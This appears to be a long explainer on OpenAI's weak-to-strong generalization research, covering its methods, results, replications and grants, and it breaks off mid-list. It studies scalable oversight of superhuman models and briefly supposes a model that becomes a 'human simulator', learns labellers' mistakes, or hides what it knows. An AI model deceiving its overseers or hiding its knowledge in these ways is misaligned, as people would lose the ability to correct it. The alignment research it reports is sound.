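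On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero for students of the smallest supervisors. It was much higher when the supervisor was closer in size to the student, exceeding 40% in some pairings. But for any given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, the opposite of the language trend. The students' accuracy levelled off and may have declined in places. If supervising superhuman models is more like chess than like the language tasks, human labels will bring out a smaller share of each new model's ability.

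Results were worst on reward modelling, where students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student. Accuracies on this task ranged from roughly 60% to 72%, so the gains were also small in absolute terms. For example, with a supervisor at 62% and a ceiling of 70%, a PGR of 10% would mean a student at 62.8%.

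This is the most worrying of the three results because companies use reward models to train assistants. A reward model that recovers only a tenth of the gap will grade much as the labellers would, so the assistant will learn to satisfy the labellers even where they are wrong. In his talk that December, Burns said this setting was "arguably what we care about even more" than the language tasks.

Burns told the Forum that the team had some ideas about why the result was so poor but did not really understand the difference. In the version of the paper published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024, Burns and colleagues suggest that base models may not naturally represent the comparison between two replies, in which case weak labels would have little existing knowledge to draw out.

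### Bootstrapping

On chess, small steps between supervisor and student worked and large ones failed, which suggested that replacing a large step with several small ones might help. Alignment researchers had discussed this idea, called bootstrapping, for years. People would align a model slightly smarter than themselves, that model would help align a slightly smarter one, and so on. Burns and colleagues tested this on chess with a chain of four models of increasing size, using small models in place of people.

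1. The smallest model learns from correct answers and then labels a set of puzzles.
2. The second model trains on those labels and labels a new set of puzzles.
3. The third model trains on the second model's labels and labels another new set.
4. The largest model trains on the third model's labels.

Each set held 50,000 puzzles, and only the first model trained on correct answers. Accuracy flattened under naive finetuning as the gap between supervisor and student widened, but with the chain of models it kept rising with student size, and the largest students gained the most.

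In preliminary tests, bootstrapping helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. Burns and colleagues think this is because PGR in the naive results had risen or stayed roughly level on those tasks as the gap widened, so short steps had no particular advantage over long ones.

A chain can also pass mistakes along, since each student may correct some of its supervisor's errors but the next model learns from those that remain. In the ICML version, Burns and colleagues leave open whether bootstrapping leads to model collapse, a deterioration that can occur when models train repeatedly on other models' output. Three rounds of training provide little evidence either way, and a chain from human supervisors to superintelligence could need many more.

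### The auxiliary confidence loss

The team found a much more effective method for the language tasks. Naive finetuning pulls the student towards the weak label even when the student already has a good idea that the label is wrong. The auxiliary confidence loss adds a second pull, towards the student's own current answer. Burns and colleagues define it as:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

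Here x is a question with a candidate answer, f(x) is the probability the student assigns to the answer being correct, and f_w(x) is the probability the supervisor assigns to it. CE is the same cross-entropy that naive finetuning uses. The term f̂_t(x) is the student's probability rounded to 1 if it is above a threshold t and to 0 otherwise. The weight α sets how much the student is trained toward its own rounded answers instead of the supervisor's probabilities. When α is 0, the formula reduces to naive finetuning, and when α is 1, the supervisor's probabilities drop out.

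For each batch of 32 examples, the method sets the threshold t so that exactly half of the student's probabilities lie above it, instead of fixing t at 50%. The team had balanced its datasets, so about half of the candidate answers should be correct, and the adaptive threshold builds this expectation into the training. With a fixed threshold, a student that leaned towards "yes" on most questions would round most of them to "yes" and then train itself to lean further. Adjusting the threshold made little difference for most models and datasets, but it helped significantly in a few cases. This adjustment is practical only when there are few possible answers, and for unbalanced datasets researchers would have to estimate the right proportion from the supervisor's predictions.

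The weight α starts at zero and rises steadily over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The student therefore first learns the task from the weak labels before it starts to rely on its own answers.

The two terms add up to a single cross-entropy with a blended target, (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂_t(x). Suppose the supervisor gives a correct answer a probability of only 30%, the student gives it 80%, and the threshold for the batch is 55%. Because 80% is above the threshold, the student's prediction rounds to 1, and with α at 0.75 the target is 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. Naive finetuning would have pulled the student down from 80% towards 30%, but the confidence loss pushes it up slightly, towards 82.5%. With α at 0.5, the target is 65%, so the student becomes less certain but keeps its answer.

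The same threshold gives these targets for two other pairs of predictions:

| Supervisor | Student | Student's rounded answer | Target with α = 0.5 | Target with α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | yes | 65% | 82.5% |
| 60% | 52% | no | 30% | 15% |
| 90% | 20% | no | 45% | 22.5% |

In the second row, both models lean towards "yes", but the target is closer to "no" because the student rated half of the batch above 55%. In the last row, the student disagrees with a confident supervisor. If the supervisor is right, the confidence loss keeps the supervisor's label from correcting the student's mistake. The method therefore needs a student that is usually right when it disagrees with its supervisor, which is more likely when the student is much more capable.

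The results fit this pattern. For smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than naive finetuning. With the largest student and the smallest supervisor, it raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. On some datasets, a supervisor with around 60% accuracy produced a student with almost 90%, close to what the same model achieved when trained on correct labels.

Burns said in December that the loss greatly improved results on about three-quarters of the language datasets. Izmailov said it made results worse on two or three of the 22. These tended to be datasets where larger models did not reliably do better even when trained on correct answers. EleutherAI later tested the loss on public models.

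Someone in the Forum audience was uneasy about a loss that encourages a model to trust its own intuition over its supervisor's judgement. The student's confidence was mostly justified in these experiments, but the loss would strengthen a confident misunderstanding of what people wanted as readily as it would real knowledge.

### Generative finetuning

An extra stage of training helped with reward modelling, where bootstrapping and the confidence loss did not. Burns and colleagues took the ChatGPT comparison data, discarded the labellers' choices, and trained the base model to predict the text of the conversations and all the candidate replies, good and bad. They then trained it on the weak labels as before.

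They hoped this would make the task more prominent inside the model. Researchers had already found that a language model trained to predict the text of online reviews develops a clear internal representation of whether a review is positive, even without any labels. The extra stage is also close to normal practice, since developers usually build a reward model from a model already finetuned on examples of good answers.

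Generative finetuning raised the PGR on reward modelling by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even though it also raised the ceiling. PGR also improved when the supervisors received the same extra training. Combining the method with "cheating" early stopping, which uses the answer key to stop training when the student is most accurate, brought PGR to roughly 30% to 40%, comparable to the results on the other tasks. A real overseer could not use this kind of early stopping.

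The text may also leak information. It includes the replies that labellers ranked last, so in principle it does not reveal which replies they preferred. But some replies may have come from people or from stronger models, and the student could learn from them how a capable assistant writes. People supervising a superhuman model would probably not have superhuman answers to train it on. For future work, Burns and colleagues propose repeating the experiment with replies from weaker models only. Until then, it is unclear how much of the gain would remain.

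### What did not help

The paper's appendix lists many methods that brought no consistent improvement. Burns and colleagues caution that they did not carefully tune every method, so some might work with more effort.

The team tried training the student on only the labels the supervisor was most confident in, keeping the top 5% to 20% in each class. The supervisors' probabilities were generally well calibrated, meaning that answers they rated 90% likely to be correct were correct about 90% of the time, so this filtering should remove many errors. In both language tasks and chess, it helped when the weak labels were only about 60% accurate, but no longer helped once accuracy reached 70% to 80%. Presumably, losing the discarded examples then hurt the student more than removing their errors helped.

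The team also tried to limit how far finetuning could change the student, so that it would not adjust itself to the supervisor's mistakes. It tried these methods:

- stronger weight decay, which keeps the model's parameters small
- dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training
- low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts finetuning to a simple kind of change in each layer
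- training a linear probe first and the rest of the model afterwards
- averaging the model's parameters over the course of training

None of these methods gave a significant improvement over naive finetuning. One possible reason is that the largest students were already fairly bad at copying their supervisors' errors.

Data augmentation did not help either. The student rephrased each question, and an extra loss term rewarded it for giving the same answer to both versions. A loss function designed for noisy labels also did not help. Adding random errors to the weak labels made students match those labels less closely, especially early in training, but did not make them more accurate in the end. Discouraging imitation is evidently not enough if nothing directs the student towards the right answer.

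Some variants of the confidence loss were more promising. One pushed the student's probabilities away from 50% in either direction. It helped in early tests with linear probes but generally did worse than the main version when the team finetuned whole models. Another variant multiplied the two models' probabilities. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 30% and the student gives it 80%, the products are 0.24 for "yes" and 0.14 for "no", which gives a target of about 63%. This beat naive finetuning on two language tasks but performed poorly compared with the main confidence loss. But it does not depend on the other examples in the batch, so researchers might be able to adapt it to tasks where the model writes out its answer.

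### What the team concluded

Burns and colleagues concluded in December 2023 that naive RLHF "will likely scale poorly to superhuman models" without additional work. In the 2024 conference version, they changed "will likely" to "may".

The weaker wording fits the evidence better, because the team did not train an assistant with its reward models or use human supervisors. The results are good evidence that a strong model does not automatically make up for shortcomings in its labels, but they give no estimate of how badly RLHF would fail if people were the weak supervisors. A more direct test, mentioned in the conference version, would be to study how well weak reward models can align an assistant.

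Burns and colleagues describe their methods as proofs of concept and do not recommend using them in practice, since none worked in every setting. The paper's main chart shows the best method for each task: the confidence loss for language, bootstrapping for chess and generative finetuning for reward modelling. An overseer facing a new task would first have to work out which of these it resembled.

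### "GPT-2 supervises GPT-4"

The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 in a glimpse into the future* reported in December 2023 that GPT-2 had supervised GPT-4. *MIT Technology Review*, which Slashdot's *OpenAI's In-House Initiative Explores Stopping an AI From Going Rogue* quoted at length, also mistakenly described the supervisor as the GPT-2 that OpenAI had released years earlier. The mistake is understandable, since Burns and Izmailov used the same shorthand in their talks.

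The supervisor was a small, GPT-2-level model from the GPT-4 family. GPT-2 itself was trained on different data and might have made different mistakes. The paper did not test whether a GPT-4 student would have overcome those mistakes more or less easily.

*MIT Technology Review* also wrote that GPT-4 performed "20% to 70% better than GPT-2" on the language tasks. Those figures appear to be the share of the gap that the student recovered, not a percentage improvement over the supervisor. If a supervisor scores 62%, a student 70% better would score 105%, which is impossible. If the ceiling is 90%, recovering 20% to 70% of the gap would put the student between about 68% and 82%.

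In OpenAI's blog post, Burns and colleagues say that GPT-4, trained with the confidence loss by a GPT-2-level supervisor, typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. This describes its accuracy on yes-or-no questions from the language datasets, not whether it had become as good an assistant as ChatGPT. In the paper's main example of reward modelling, the task closest to training an assistant, the student was a smaller model than GPT-4, at about the level of GPT-3.5.

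## Why the student beats its supervisor: the team's own tests

Naive finetuning trains a student to match its supervisor's labels, including the mistakes, yet the student usually ends up more accurate than the supervisor. To find out why, Burns and colleagues examined how well students copy their supervisors' mistakes and how much of each task the students had already learned.

### How much a student copies

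Overfitting usually means that a model memorises its training examples and then does worse on new ones, which tends to take several passes through the data. Students of weak supervisors could start getting worse during the first pass, because they were picking up patterns in the supervisor's mistakes that carry over to new questions.

When the student was only a little stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy typically kept rising during training, but when the gap was large, accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first pass through the data. Stopping each run when its accuracy against the correct answers peaked would have added about 15 percentage points of PGR on the language tasks and about 5 on reward modelling. These figures may be slightly too high, because choosing the highest of many noisy measurements favours those that are high by chance.

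On the language tasks, the team's actual stopping rule used agreement with held-out weak labels and captured only about 5 of the 15 points. For large gaps between student and supervisor, stopping by the answer key beat the team's rule by about 15 points under naive finetuning, but by only about 5 with the confidence loss.

Others have seen the same pattern. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran a simplified simulation in which a well-prepared student quickly overtook its supervisor, then slowly fell back towards the supervisor's level. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* reports overfitting on maths problems and warns that simply filtering out wrong labels can leave a poorer set of questions, so that students do badly on hard ones.

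The team also measured agreement, the share of test questions on which student and supervisor give the same answer. Under naive finetuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the student must have copied some of the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose a supervisor gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. A student that copied none of its mistakes could agree with it on at most 70. If the student matches 66 of the right answers and copies 18 of the 30 mistakes, the two agree on 84 questions. The student still beats its supervisor with 78 right answers, the 66 it matched plus the 12 questions where it didn't copy a mistake.

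The confidence loss lowered agreement between students and their supervisors, mainly because students copied fewer of the supervisors' mistakes. In a few of the loss's most successful cases, agreement fell below the student's own accuracy. On yes-or-no questions, this happens only when the student copies fewer than half of the supervisor's mistakes.

Most surprisingly, larger students agreed less with their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did. Larger networks can fit more complicated patterns, so one would expect them to copy better. The trend held even without early stopping, and overall agreement also fell with student size in chess and reward modelling. Earlier studies of distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs, had also found that models are surprisingly bad at copying each other.

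This is compatible with the overfitting result, because a large student can copy fewer of its supervisor's mistakes than a small one and still copy more at the end of training than it did halfway through.

### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

If students outperform their supervisors because they fail to copy the supervisors' mistakes, they should improve less when those mistakes are easier to copy. Burns and colleagues first tested this with linear probes. They recorded the numbers a mid-sized model computed while processing questions from SciQ, a science dataset. The supervisor was a probe that could use only some of these numbers, and the student was a probe that could use all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly by ignoring the rest. The supervisor was trained on 10,000 correct answers and then labelled another 13,000 questions for the student, which performed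 barely better than the supervisor.

The team then flipped some of the correct answers at random, so that the labels were exactly as accurate as the supervisor's. This time the student did much better than its labels, because random mistakes average out with enough data. If 30% of labels are wrong at random, about 70% are still right within any large group of similar questions, so the rule that fits the group best is the correct one.

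In a third version, the team combined the two kinds of mistake by adding random errors to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 of the numbers. Students trained on these labels came close to the accuracy of the supervisor's original labels, removing the random errors but keeping the systematic ones.

Where the errors fell also mattered in the language datasets. The team made several sets of labels with the same error rate as a real weak supervisor, but placed the errors differently: at random, on the longest questions, on the shortest, on those where the ceiling model was least sure, or on those it got right most confidently. PGR varied widely between these sets. Students learned errors on long questions much faster than a real supervisor's errors. With random errors, they often kept improving throughout training. So a labeller who always approves long answers could be a much worse supervisor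 than one who errs at random, even if both are right 80% of the time.

In the most extreme test, the team made copying trivial by ending every question with the supervisor's verdict, in a form such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could then match its training labels by repeating a word from the prompt. Average PGR fell to 0.002 with naive finetuning and 0.046 with the confidence loss, compared with roughly 0.2 and 0.8 normally. The 0.046 average had an uncertainty of 0.108, so it is indistinguishable from zero, although the confidence loss still helped on several tasks. The student had the same pretraining as before and only the difficulty of copying had changed, so knowing the task is evidently not enough if copying the supervisor is easier.

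### Mistakes that models share

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* later measured how similar the mistakes of real models are, using 12 pairs of supervisor and student on 15 of the language tasks. Its similarity measure corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Two models that are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes would agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions (81% where both are right and 1% where both are wrong). If they actually agree on 91%, which is halfway from 82% to 100%, their similarity is 0.5.

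Students gained more on tasks where they had been less similar to their supervisors before training. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but much of it reflected the difference in accuracy between the two models before the student was trained. Adjusting for that difference shrank the correlation to −0.35, so making different mistakes from the supervisor still seems to help.

The same experiment suggests that supervisors can also pass on knowledge. Weakly supervised students correctly answered 71.9% of the questions that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model got right, which fits the idea of elicitation. They also correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong, which the paper attributes to knowledge from the supervisor. Some of that 42.2% may be luck, since a second copy of the ceiling model, trained on the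 same data in a different order, would probably get some of those questions right too.

The paper also finds that, across 130 models, more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same tendency. In one case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the two have no publicly stated connection.

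These findings are compatible with the result that larger students copy fewer mistakes, because that result concerns students much stronger than their supervisors. The findings matter more for bootstrapping, where supervisor and student are close in ability.

One might hope to avoid shared mistakes by choosing a supervisor from another model family. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested a related idea by having pairs of models judge the same claims. They call it false agreement when both models accept a false claim, and its rate is

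FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Using one way of reading judgements from the models' activations, they found that the average correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. For two models that each accept 20% of false claims, this difference would lower false agreement from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving both error rates to 10%, with the correlation still at 0.36, would lower it to 4.2%.

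In the experiments, false agreement was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them by that method, and 8.4% within and 8.9% across by another, so mixing families made little difference. The study did not train one model on another's labels, but it suggests that a more accurate supervisor may help more than one from a different family.

### Misleading cues and unfamiliar data

Some mistakes come from a spurious correlation, a misleading cue in the supervisor's training data. If most photographs of cows show pasture and most of camels show desert, a supervisor may rely on the background and label a cow on sand as a camel. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, asked whether a student can overcome such errors.

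Their answer depends on the share of atypical photographs, such as cows on sand, in each dataset. This share is a in the supervisor's training data, b in the student's and c in the test data. In their mathematical model, if the supervisor and student represent backgrounds in completely different ways and the student has plenty of data, the extra error caused by backgrounds is proportional to (c − a)² for the supervisor and (b − a)² for the student.

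Suppose 10% of the supervisor's photographs and half of the test photographs are atypical. The supervisor's extra error is then proportional to 0.4², or 0.16. If 10% of the student's photographs are also atypical, the student's extra error is zero. If half are, its extra error is the same as the supervisor's. Balancing the student's data removes its advantage because the student is then trained on many more photographs that the supervisor labels badly.

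Experiments on four image datasets followed this pattern. Students of supervisors trained on unbalanced data gained most when their own data were similarly unbalanced. Retraining the students on the examples they were most confident about, with a loss less sensitive to wrong labels, improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. These students were simple classifiers on top of frozen image models, so the size of the effect in a fully finetuned language model is less clear.

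A more general problem is distribution shift, where a model has to work on data unlike its training data. As noted earlier, students can do worse than their supervisors when the supervisors label unfamiliar data. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict from a supervisor's activations whether each of its labels was correct, and kept only the labels that scored highest. The network was trained on one multiple-choice benchmark and worked well on others, but it was less reliable when the task format changed, for example to chess. An overseer could train such a filter on tasks with known answers, but would have to hope that it still worked on tasks without them.

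### What the student already knew

One of the people who asked about ignoring the supervisor at Burns's talk spoke of a "step size of zero", meaning training that leaves the model unchanged. Burns conceded that this was competitive for the largest models, and the paper's prompting experiment shows why. It took little supervision to bring out what these models knew. On seven language datasets, the team described the task in a prompt, either alone (zero-shot) or with five solved examples (five-shot). Most models did badly, but the largest did far better, and on many tasks five correctly labeled examples worked about as well as finetuning on correct labels. When the five labels came from the weak supervisor, the largest models matched or beat naive finetuning on weak labels, though finetuning with the confidence loss was still generally better.

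The chess students that ended up worse than they were before fine-tuning are a clearer case of supervision doing harm. Pretraining had already taught the models to suggest moves, and the larger models did this better than the smaller ones.

Results from later studies show that PGR hides this problem. The first two rows below come from Uzunoğlu and colleagues, who averaged five multiple-choice benchmarks. The third comes from *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. The PGRs are calculated from the average accuracies, and the "untrained" PGR is the PGR the student would have had if finetuning had changed nothing.

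| Student | Supervisor | Untrained student | Student after weak labels | Ceiling | PGR, untrained | PGR, after weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 81.2% | 81% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.0% | 78% | 97% |
| Average of 12 pairs | 79.2% | 75.1% | 82.5% | 86.3% | −58% | 46% |

OLMo2-13B has a PGR of 83%, but it would have had 81% without learning anything from its supervisor. Qwen3-14B learned a good deal from its supervisor. The supervisors in these two rows had not been finetuned on the benchmarks, so they were weaker than those in the original setup. The supervisors in the third row had been finetuned, and they did better than the untrained students, so a student could not have beaten its supervisor by ignoring the labels.

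A model can also ignore the supervisor without relying on a prompt. The label-free method of Wen and colleagues matched correct labels on three benchmarks where zero-shot prompting was often no better than guessing. But the method did no better than chance when the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, since nothing in the task pointed to that preference. A model can learn what people want even from inaccurate labels when it would not guess this by itself.

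Burns and colleagues also used linear probes to test how easily the right answers could be read from a student's activations. On a selection of language tasks, probes trained on correct answers averaged 72% accuracy, while finetuning the whole model on correct answers reached 82%. When the team finetuned the model on weak labels first and then trained a probe on correct answers, accuracy was 78%, which closed 60% of the gap between probing and full finetuning and noticeably beat the naive student's own answers. Training on flawed labels had made the right answers easier to find inside the model, including some that it did not give. An overseer could not use this procedure directly, because the probe needs correct answers, but the result suggests looking for a way to find the same information without them.

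Yao and colleagues traced when this knowledge appears, using 471 saved versions of two models from different points in pretraining. Students made from the earliest versions failed to beat their supervisors at judging which replies were more helpful or harmless. Students made from later versions succeeded, and the gains then levelled off. A linear probe's accuracy predicted a student's success better than the model's pretraining loss did. This result is partly built into the experiment, because the students were themselves linear classifiers on frozen activations. Still, the early failures are good evidence that the gains depend on what the model has already learned in pretraining.

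### Imitation saliency and pretraining leakage

The two explanations correspond to two differences that Burns and colleagues identified between their experiment and the future problem of supervising superhuman models. They call the first imitation saliency. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, including their mistakes, because they learn from text that people wrote. The students in the experiment had no comparable practice at predicting the mistakes of small models. A superhuman model might therefore become a human simulator much more easily than GPT-4 learned to imitate its supervisor.

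The team's tests show that this difference could matter a great deal. Larger students copied fewer mistakes, so the results looked better as models grew, but the trend could reverse if larger models are also better at predicting their supervisors. The test with the verdict in the prompt shows how little of the student's advantage might remain in the worst case. That test probably overstates the danger, since a future model would usually have to infer a person's verdict instead of reading it. A more realistic test would first train the student to predict the supervisor, using a large amount of the supervisor's output, and then finetune it on the weak labels.

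The second disanalogy is pretraining leakage. The models' pretraining text almost certainly contained questions much like those in the language datasets, along with good human answers, whereas a future model's pretraining text may contain no examples of the superhuman knowledge people want to elicit from it. The team conjectured that leakage helps prompting more than finetuning, and that prompting would therefore look better in 2023 than later, but did not test this.

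The experiment with AlexNet and DINO avoided this kind of leakage, but only for images. In language models, Wen and colleagues' label-free method was 80% accurate at identifying which of two blog posts a man had written, compared with about 60% for people, so elicitation can bring out an ability that exceeds people's. But people often reveal their gender in what they write online, and the models could have learned from many such examples, so this is a weaker test than eliciting a skill that no person has demonstrated. Neither experiment tests a model that deliberately hides what it knows.

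## The released code, the grants and the first replications, December 2023 to 2024

The Superalignment team wanted other researchers to take up these questions. On 9 December 2023, Burns told his audience, "I think you can do much better than us." On 14 December, OpenAI released code with the paper and opened a $10 million grant programme. Burns and colleagues said in the blog post that both were meant to kickstart research in the area.

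### What the code could reproduce

For the release, five of the paper's authors rewrote the yes-or-no classification experiment, including the confidence loss, for language models that anyone can download. They also added a program for the image experiment with AlexNet and DINO. The released code is therefore not the code that produced the paper's results. In a notice in the repository, they warn that it is not well tested and does not use the paper's exact settings, but say that in their experience it gave similar results "when using large model size gaps and multiple seeds". A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples, so repeating a run with several seeds shows how much the result depends on chance.

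The repository's example command uses GPT-2 medium as the supervisor and GPT-2 large as the student on SciQ, a dataset of science questions. It uses 1,000 examples for training and only 100 for testing. At 70% accuracy, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points, so the example can show that the program works but provides little evidence about generalization.

One user ran the code on a single rented graphics card, after changing a line that no longer worked with newer software. Trained on correct answers, GPT-2 scored 65.0% and GPT-2 medium, which is about three times as large, scored 69.9%. When GPT-2 medium learned from GPT-2's labels, it scored 65.5%, a PGR of about 10%. But a new copy of GPT-2 trained on the same labels scored 65.2%, and the 0.3-point difference between the two students could easily be chance. The gap between the models was small and the user reported only one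 run of each, both of which the notice advises against.

The repository has no code for chess or reward modelling. Outsiders could rebuild the chess experiment, since the Lichess puzzles are public. For reward modelling they would have had to use other collections of human preferences, so any difference in results might have come from the data. Since the paper's plots do not name the datasets, someone who got a strange result on BoolQ, one of the 22 language datasets, could not check whether OpenAI had seen the same thing.

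The released code made it easy to change one part of the experiment and keep the rest. By February 2024, Sang, Wang and colleagues were using SciQ in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* to test whether several weak supervisors together could give better labels than one. A year later, *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reused most of OpenAI's code, with its default learning rates, to compare 28 supervisors of the same student, Qwen-7B. Judging by their names, the supervisors ranged from 61 million to 774 million parameters and came from Google, Apple, Baidu and several other developers.

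OpenAI's supervisors all came from one model family and differed mainly in size. With public models, researchers could also vary the supervisors' architecture and pretraining data, and therefore the kinds of mistakes in their labels.

Questions about scale were much harder to study outside OpenAI. The confidence loss had its largest effect when the student had used millions of times as much computing power as its supervisor, and few university groups could finetune models large enough to look for that effect. Only OpenAI could investigate the poor results on ChatGPT's comparison data, because nobody else had the data.

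### The list of open problems

Burns and colleagues ended their paper with a list of research problems in three areas: setups that better resemble the future problem, methods that scale, and a scientific understanding of the results. They expected that solving superalignment would take substantial progress in all three.

They ask others to improve the setup by removing the known disanalogies, looking for new ones, and moving from yes-or-no questions to tasks with complicated written answers. They also suggest training an assistant against a weakly supervised reward model with a high PGR, to test whether the reward model's scores remain reliable under optimisation.

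The suggestions for new methods start from properties that the right answers should have and that researchers might be able to measure without already knowing those answers. A good student model should disagree with its supervisor where the supervisor is wrong. The concept it learns should be natural to it, so that finetuning doesn't have to change the model much. Its answers should also be consistent. If it judges a program safe, for instance, it should not report a back door in the same program when asked in different words.

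These properties are more useful for ruling out bad students than for identifying good ones, because none is enough on its own. A student can disagree with its supervisor and be wrong, and a human simulator could be perfectly consistent by always giving the same person's beliefs.

The scientific questions include why reward modelling went so much worse than the language tasks, what makes a concept easy to elicit, and whether results from small gaps between models can predict results from much larger gaps. Burns and colleagues also ask how much the supervisor's mistakes matter. At the OpenAI Forum, Burns described people mislabelling 1% of their examples of good and bad behaviour, and said the team did not have a good understanding of whether that would be a serious problem.

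In December, an audience member asked Burns whether an overseer could estimate a student's error rate without any correct labels. Burns said he strongly suspected it was possible, for example by measuring how underspecified the task is. An overseer has more reason to trust a way of generalizing if it is the only one that fits the training labels, and should probably trust none if several fit but give very different answers to new questions.

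A simple version would train several students on the same labels with different seeds and compare their answers. If two students give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one must be wrong. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because students made from the same base model could all learn the same mistake. Small public models are good enough for such experiments.

### The Superalignment Fast Grants

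OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants was a $10 million programme in partnership with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing power and research costs. Applicants didn't need experience in alignment. Applications were due by 18 February 2024, and OpenAI promised to answer within four weeks of the deadline.

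Weak-to-strong generalization came first in the list of research directions, ahead of interpretability and scalable oversight. The list also included honesty, robustness against adversarial inputs, and tests of dangerous behaviour.

Burns had said in his December talk that OpenAI planned to give $7 million in grants and more than $2 million in prizes for the best work building on the paper over the following year. OpenAI then dropped the prizes and moved the money into the grants, which funded proposals on any part of superalignment. This left no money set aside for weak-to-strong generalization.

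A few days after applications closed, Burns said at the Forum that the team had received "many thousands" of them. OpenAI asked grant winners to email a short progress update every quarter and expected them to make their results public. It also planned to invite them to a shared Slack workspace and to office hours with its researchers. But OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, about three months after the application deadline.

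OpenAI does not appear to have published a list of recipients or said how much of the money went to weak-to-strong generalization. Some recipients announced their own awards. The University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024) gives an acceptance rate below 2%. That is plausible, since $10 million would cover at most 100 awards at the $100,000 minimum. The Oxford grant paid for a doctoral student's work on mechanistic interpretability, so it can't be counted as support for the small-model experiment.

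Without a list of recipients, it is hard to tell how much of the later research on weak-to-strong generalization would have happened without the grants. Other funders have been more open. The Alignment Project, a later fund run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), announced its first 60 grantees and reported that they came from more than 800 applications. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of that fund's £27 million.

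OpenAI has since started another programme for outsiders. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*, its fellows receive a stipend, computing power and mentoring from September 2026 to February 2027, and must produce a paper, benchmark or dataset.

### EleutherAI's replication

The most thorough early replication came from EleutherAI's interpretability team in 2024. The team used Alibaba's Qwen1.5 0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, to supervise Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has eight billion. They used the 22 language datasets from the paper, splitting SciQ into two versions (with and without a supporting passage), and added two more, for a total of 25.

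EleutherAI followed a procedure close to OpenAI's, but made three passes through the data instead of two and finetuned the models with LoRA, which needs much less memory than full finetuning. It also used the confidence loss by default, with α at 0.5, so its main results do not test naive finetuning.

EleutherAI calculated PGR from the area under the ROC curve (AUC), while OpenAI used accuracy, so their PGRs are not directly comparable. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A model that gave every correct answer a probability of 90% and every wrong answer 60% would have a perfect AUC but an accuracy of only 50% on balanced data, because it would classify every answer as correct.

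On four datasets, OpenBookQA and three about ethics, all the models had an AUC above 0.999, which left no gap to recover. OpenBookQA consists of school science questions, so a near-perfect score from such a small supervisor is surprising. Perhaps converting the questions to yes-or-no form gave the answers away. PGR was positive on each of the other 21 datasets. This is good evidence that the basic effect does not depend on OpenAI's private models or on using a supervisor and student from the same family.

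#### Attempts to improve on it

EleutherAI then tried to strengthen the effect, guided by an analogy with Bayesian reasoning, in which a belief depends on the evidence and on how plausible it was beforehand. The weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's rule than for the truth, because that rule fits all of them. The student can still end up closer to the truth if its pretraining made the truth much more plausible than the supervisor's rule.

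Suppose the student initially considers the truth 1,000 times more plausible than the supervisor's rule, and every mistaken label is twice as likely under the supervisor's rule. After ten mistaken labels, the evidence favours the supervisor's rule by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which is just enough to cancel the student's initial preference for the truth. This analogy fits the finding that students often improve at first and later pick up their supervisors' mistakes, although neural networks don't literally calculate such odds. It also suggests looking for methods that make the student rely more on what it already believes.

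One such method was strong-to-strong training. The finished student relabels its own training examples, and a fresh copy of Llama is trained on the new labels. If the student is better than its supervisor, the new labels should be better too, and a copy that imitated them perfectly would do no worse than the first student. EleutherAI ran two rounds and found no consistent improvement. It noted that after many rounds the student might drift to whatever answer came most naturally to it, even one unrelated to the task.

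Neither of two changes to the loss function was convincingly better than ordinary cross-entropy. One used the student's own probabilities without rounding them to 0 or 1, which amounts to penalizing the student for being unsure. The other skipped examples on which the student was already confident.

The remaining experiments used probes on the activations halfway through Llama's 32 layers, before any finetuning. EleutherAI trained two kinds of probe on the weak labels. A nearest-neighbour probe judges an example by the labels of the 50 examples with the most similar activations, and logistic regression looks for a single direction that separates "yes" from "no". It then used them in three ways:

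- as classifiers in their own right, in place of a finetuned student
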